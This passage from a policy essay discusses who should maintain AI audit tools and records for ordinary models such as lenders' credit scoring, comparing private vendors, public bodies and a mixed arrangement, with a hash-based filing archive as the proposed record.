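Ojewale and colleagues, who studied audit tools and interviewed practitioners up to 2023, make the broadest case for public support. They propose a central collection of tools and procedures, long-term maintenance plans, and funding for both, written into the laws that require audits. All their interviewees wanted shared infrastructure, which is less surprising given that the researchers found many of them through their own professional contacts and that few auditors would refuse free tools.

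The interviewees' detailed suggestions are more useful. A founder or executive at a start-up imagined "an independent database archive" that many organisations could use to build their own products. A journalist wanted funders who would pay for maintenance over many years, and suggested giving tools an expiry date. Such a date could have warned readers that the whylogs introduction was outdated. The researchers found no registry of audit reports.

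The UK government has chosen to develop a private market. In its September 2025 roadmap, it notes that Britain's assurance market is larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France. It also admits that assurance firms struggle to find skilled people and to keep up with AI. A minister told MPs that the aim was a "world-leading AI assurance market", according to UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025). In 2024, DSIT planned a website to increase demand for assurance by giving companies information about it.

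Britain's roadmap considers three ways to raise the quality of assurance: registering or certifying the people who do the work, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. Professional bodies have mostly welcomed it. BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* supports a new profession with a code of ethics. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) notes that people still disagree about what good assurance looks like. wildandempty, in *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, objects that the government set out to shape a market without discussing regulation of the products.

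None of the three measures would keep a vendor in business or preserve its customers' records. A certified professional can work for a start-up that soon closes. Accrediting firms could help if accreditation came with conditions. An accredited vendor might have to accept the notice and export terms that a careful lender puts in its contract, and show each year that a customer can restore its records. These conditions would resemble the AI Act's rules for notified bodies, and vendors could accept them because accreditation would attract banks as customers.

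In June 2026 techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reported that investors now ask for assurance evidence, insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and buyers are starting to put AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in reporting growing demand. If techUK is right, customers will pay for some monitoring that the state then need not provide, but they may not pay for every kind. Fiddler withdrew its ready-made fairness metrics while demand for its agent tools was growing.

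The British position is also less purely private than the roadmap suggests, since the same government pays for Inspect, which is public software for examining the most advanced models. The government leaves the examination of ordinary models, such as the lender's credit model, to the market. Public spending on advanced models is easier to justify because they raise questions of national security. But far more people will be refused a loan by an ordinary scoring model than will ever be affected by the rare disasters that Inspect's users study, so the case for some public help with ordinary models seems good.

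Grants would be the cheapest form of that help. The UK roadmap came with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, but SHAP's users in 2023 needed somebody to update old code. To take invented figures, suppose 500 lenders each spend two days a month keeping an open-source tool working, or 12,000 days a year between them. If better maintenance of the original code cut that by a tenth, they would save 1,200 days a year, more than five people's full-time work. Two paid maintainers might be enough. No single lender would pay for them, since it would bear the whole cost and get one five-hundredth of the benefit.

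### Politics, speed and competition

A lender should not assume that a government will go on maintaining a fairness tool after an election, because governments change their minds about what AI testing is for. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. Neither change shows that anyone altered a test result.

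An open licence protects code well against this, but it doesn't protect a testing service, whose owner decides which systems to test and what to publish. Governments also use AI, for example to look for benefit fraud, so a ministry that ran the national archive would hold evidence about its own systems. That conflict of interest would be much like the one created by OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo. A body that answers to parliament, or several universities with separate funding, would be a better choice to run the archive.

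The UK AI Security Institute updates its testing software often, which weakens the objection that public infrastructure develops slowly. Its *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) came out on 26 September 2026, and the version number suggests about two releases a week since May 2024. A companion library of ready-made tests had a new version on 23 November, according to the institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Both packages are still labelled "beta", so users should expect changes.

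But the institute's own researchers use Inspect and presumably complain when it breaks. A public credit-monitoring tool would have no such users unless a public lender or a financial regulator adopted it. Without their feedback, its developers could spend years building functions that no bank wants.

Vendors could reasonably object to competing with a free product. If a public tool took their customers and a later government cut the tool's budget, lenders could end up with neither the public tool nor the vendors' products. The public body can reduce this risk by supplying only what vendors have little reason to supply. It might publish plain code for common drift and fairness measures, along with test data and the correct answers. A vendor could build the code into its own product. A lender changing tools could run the test data through the new one before switching. If the answer should be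 0.17 and the tool gives 0.02, the lender would know that the settings differ.

### An archive without the raw data

A national archive of complete loan records would be dangerous. It would hold the debts and missed payments of millions of people, and one theft could expose them all. The police or the tax authority might also ask to search it, even if the law that created it forbade this.

The reason to leave the records out is privacy, and most of the benefit does not require the raw data. Storage cost is not a reason, because at the earlier estimate of two gigabytes a year for each lender, 1,000 lenders would produce two terabytes a year, which fits on one disk.

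In a more limited design, the lender keeps its own records. At the end of March, it sends the archive a hash of those records, along with the monthly report, the income bands and formula behind the drift index, and the tool's name and version. The archive returns a signed, dated receipt. Even if each report took two megabytes, 1,000 lenders would send only 24 gigabytes a year.

Suppose the vendor closes in May and the applicant complains three years later. The auditor gets the March report from the archive, asks the lender for the records, and calculates their hash. If it matches the filed hash, nobody has changed the records since the lender filed it. The auditor can then recompute the 0.17 from the records and the archived settings, without the vendor.

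The limits of this design depend on what goes wrong:

- If the lender has lost its records, the auditor can still read the report but cannot check it or explain the refusal.
- If the lender filed a false report in March, the archive will faithfully preserve it.
- If the lender filed nothing, the gap is visible. A regulator could ask about it within weeks, long before a complaint.

The reports can reveal individual applicants' results. If only three people from a small ethnic group applied in March and the report gives their acceptance rate as 0%, anyone who knows that one of them applied can tell that they were rejected. The archive could require lenders to combine groups with fewer than, say, ten applicants. Reports also contain business information, so the public might see only the filing dates, while regulators and authorised auditors could read the rest.

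Companies could publish reports on their own websites, which would be cheaper than public infrastructure but a poor substitute for it. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to post a summary of a bias audit, but they may remove it six months after they last use the tool. An applicant who sues after the summary is removed would need to find a saved copy.

### Private, public and mixed arrangements

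In a mixed arrangement, private vendors would run the daily monitoring, a public body would maintain reference code and the limited archive, and the lender would keep its raw records.

| | Private vendors only | Public body runs everything | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Depends on investors and buyers; three closures came with 45 to 92 days' notice | Depends on budgets; CVE's users had about a day's public warning | One part can fail while the others survive |
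| Independence | Vendor needs paying customers, and an AI developer may buy it | No need to please customers, but ministers can interfere | Neither vendor nor ministers control all the evidence |
| Cost | Customers pay, and pay again when they have to switch | Taxpayers also pay for banks that could afford their own tools | Small public budget; customers still pay for monitoring |
| Privacy | Each vendor may hold many customers' raw records | One very large target if it stores raw records | Archive holds none, though the vendor may |
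| Speed | Fast for functions that sell | Fast when the public body uses the tool itself | Vendors can move fast; shared definitions change slowly |

The mixed arrangement looks best for the lender, but with three organisations involved, each may assume that another is checking the connections between them. If a software update stopped the monthly filing, the monitoring would continue and the lender might not notice the problem until an auditor asked. The archive should therefore send a reminder whenever a filing is late.

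Public infrastructure would take time to build. Grants could begin first, because the libraries and many of their maintainers already exist, and a government can stop a grant that does not work. Reference code would need agreement on a few definitions. The archive would probably need a law requiring lenders to file, since mostly those with little to hide would do so voluntarily.
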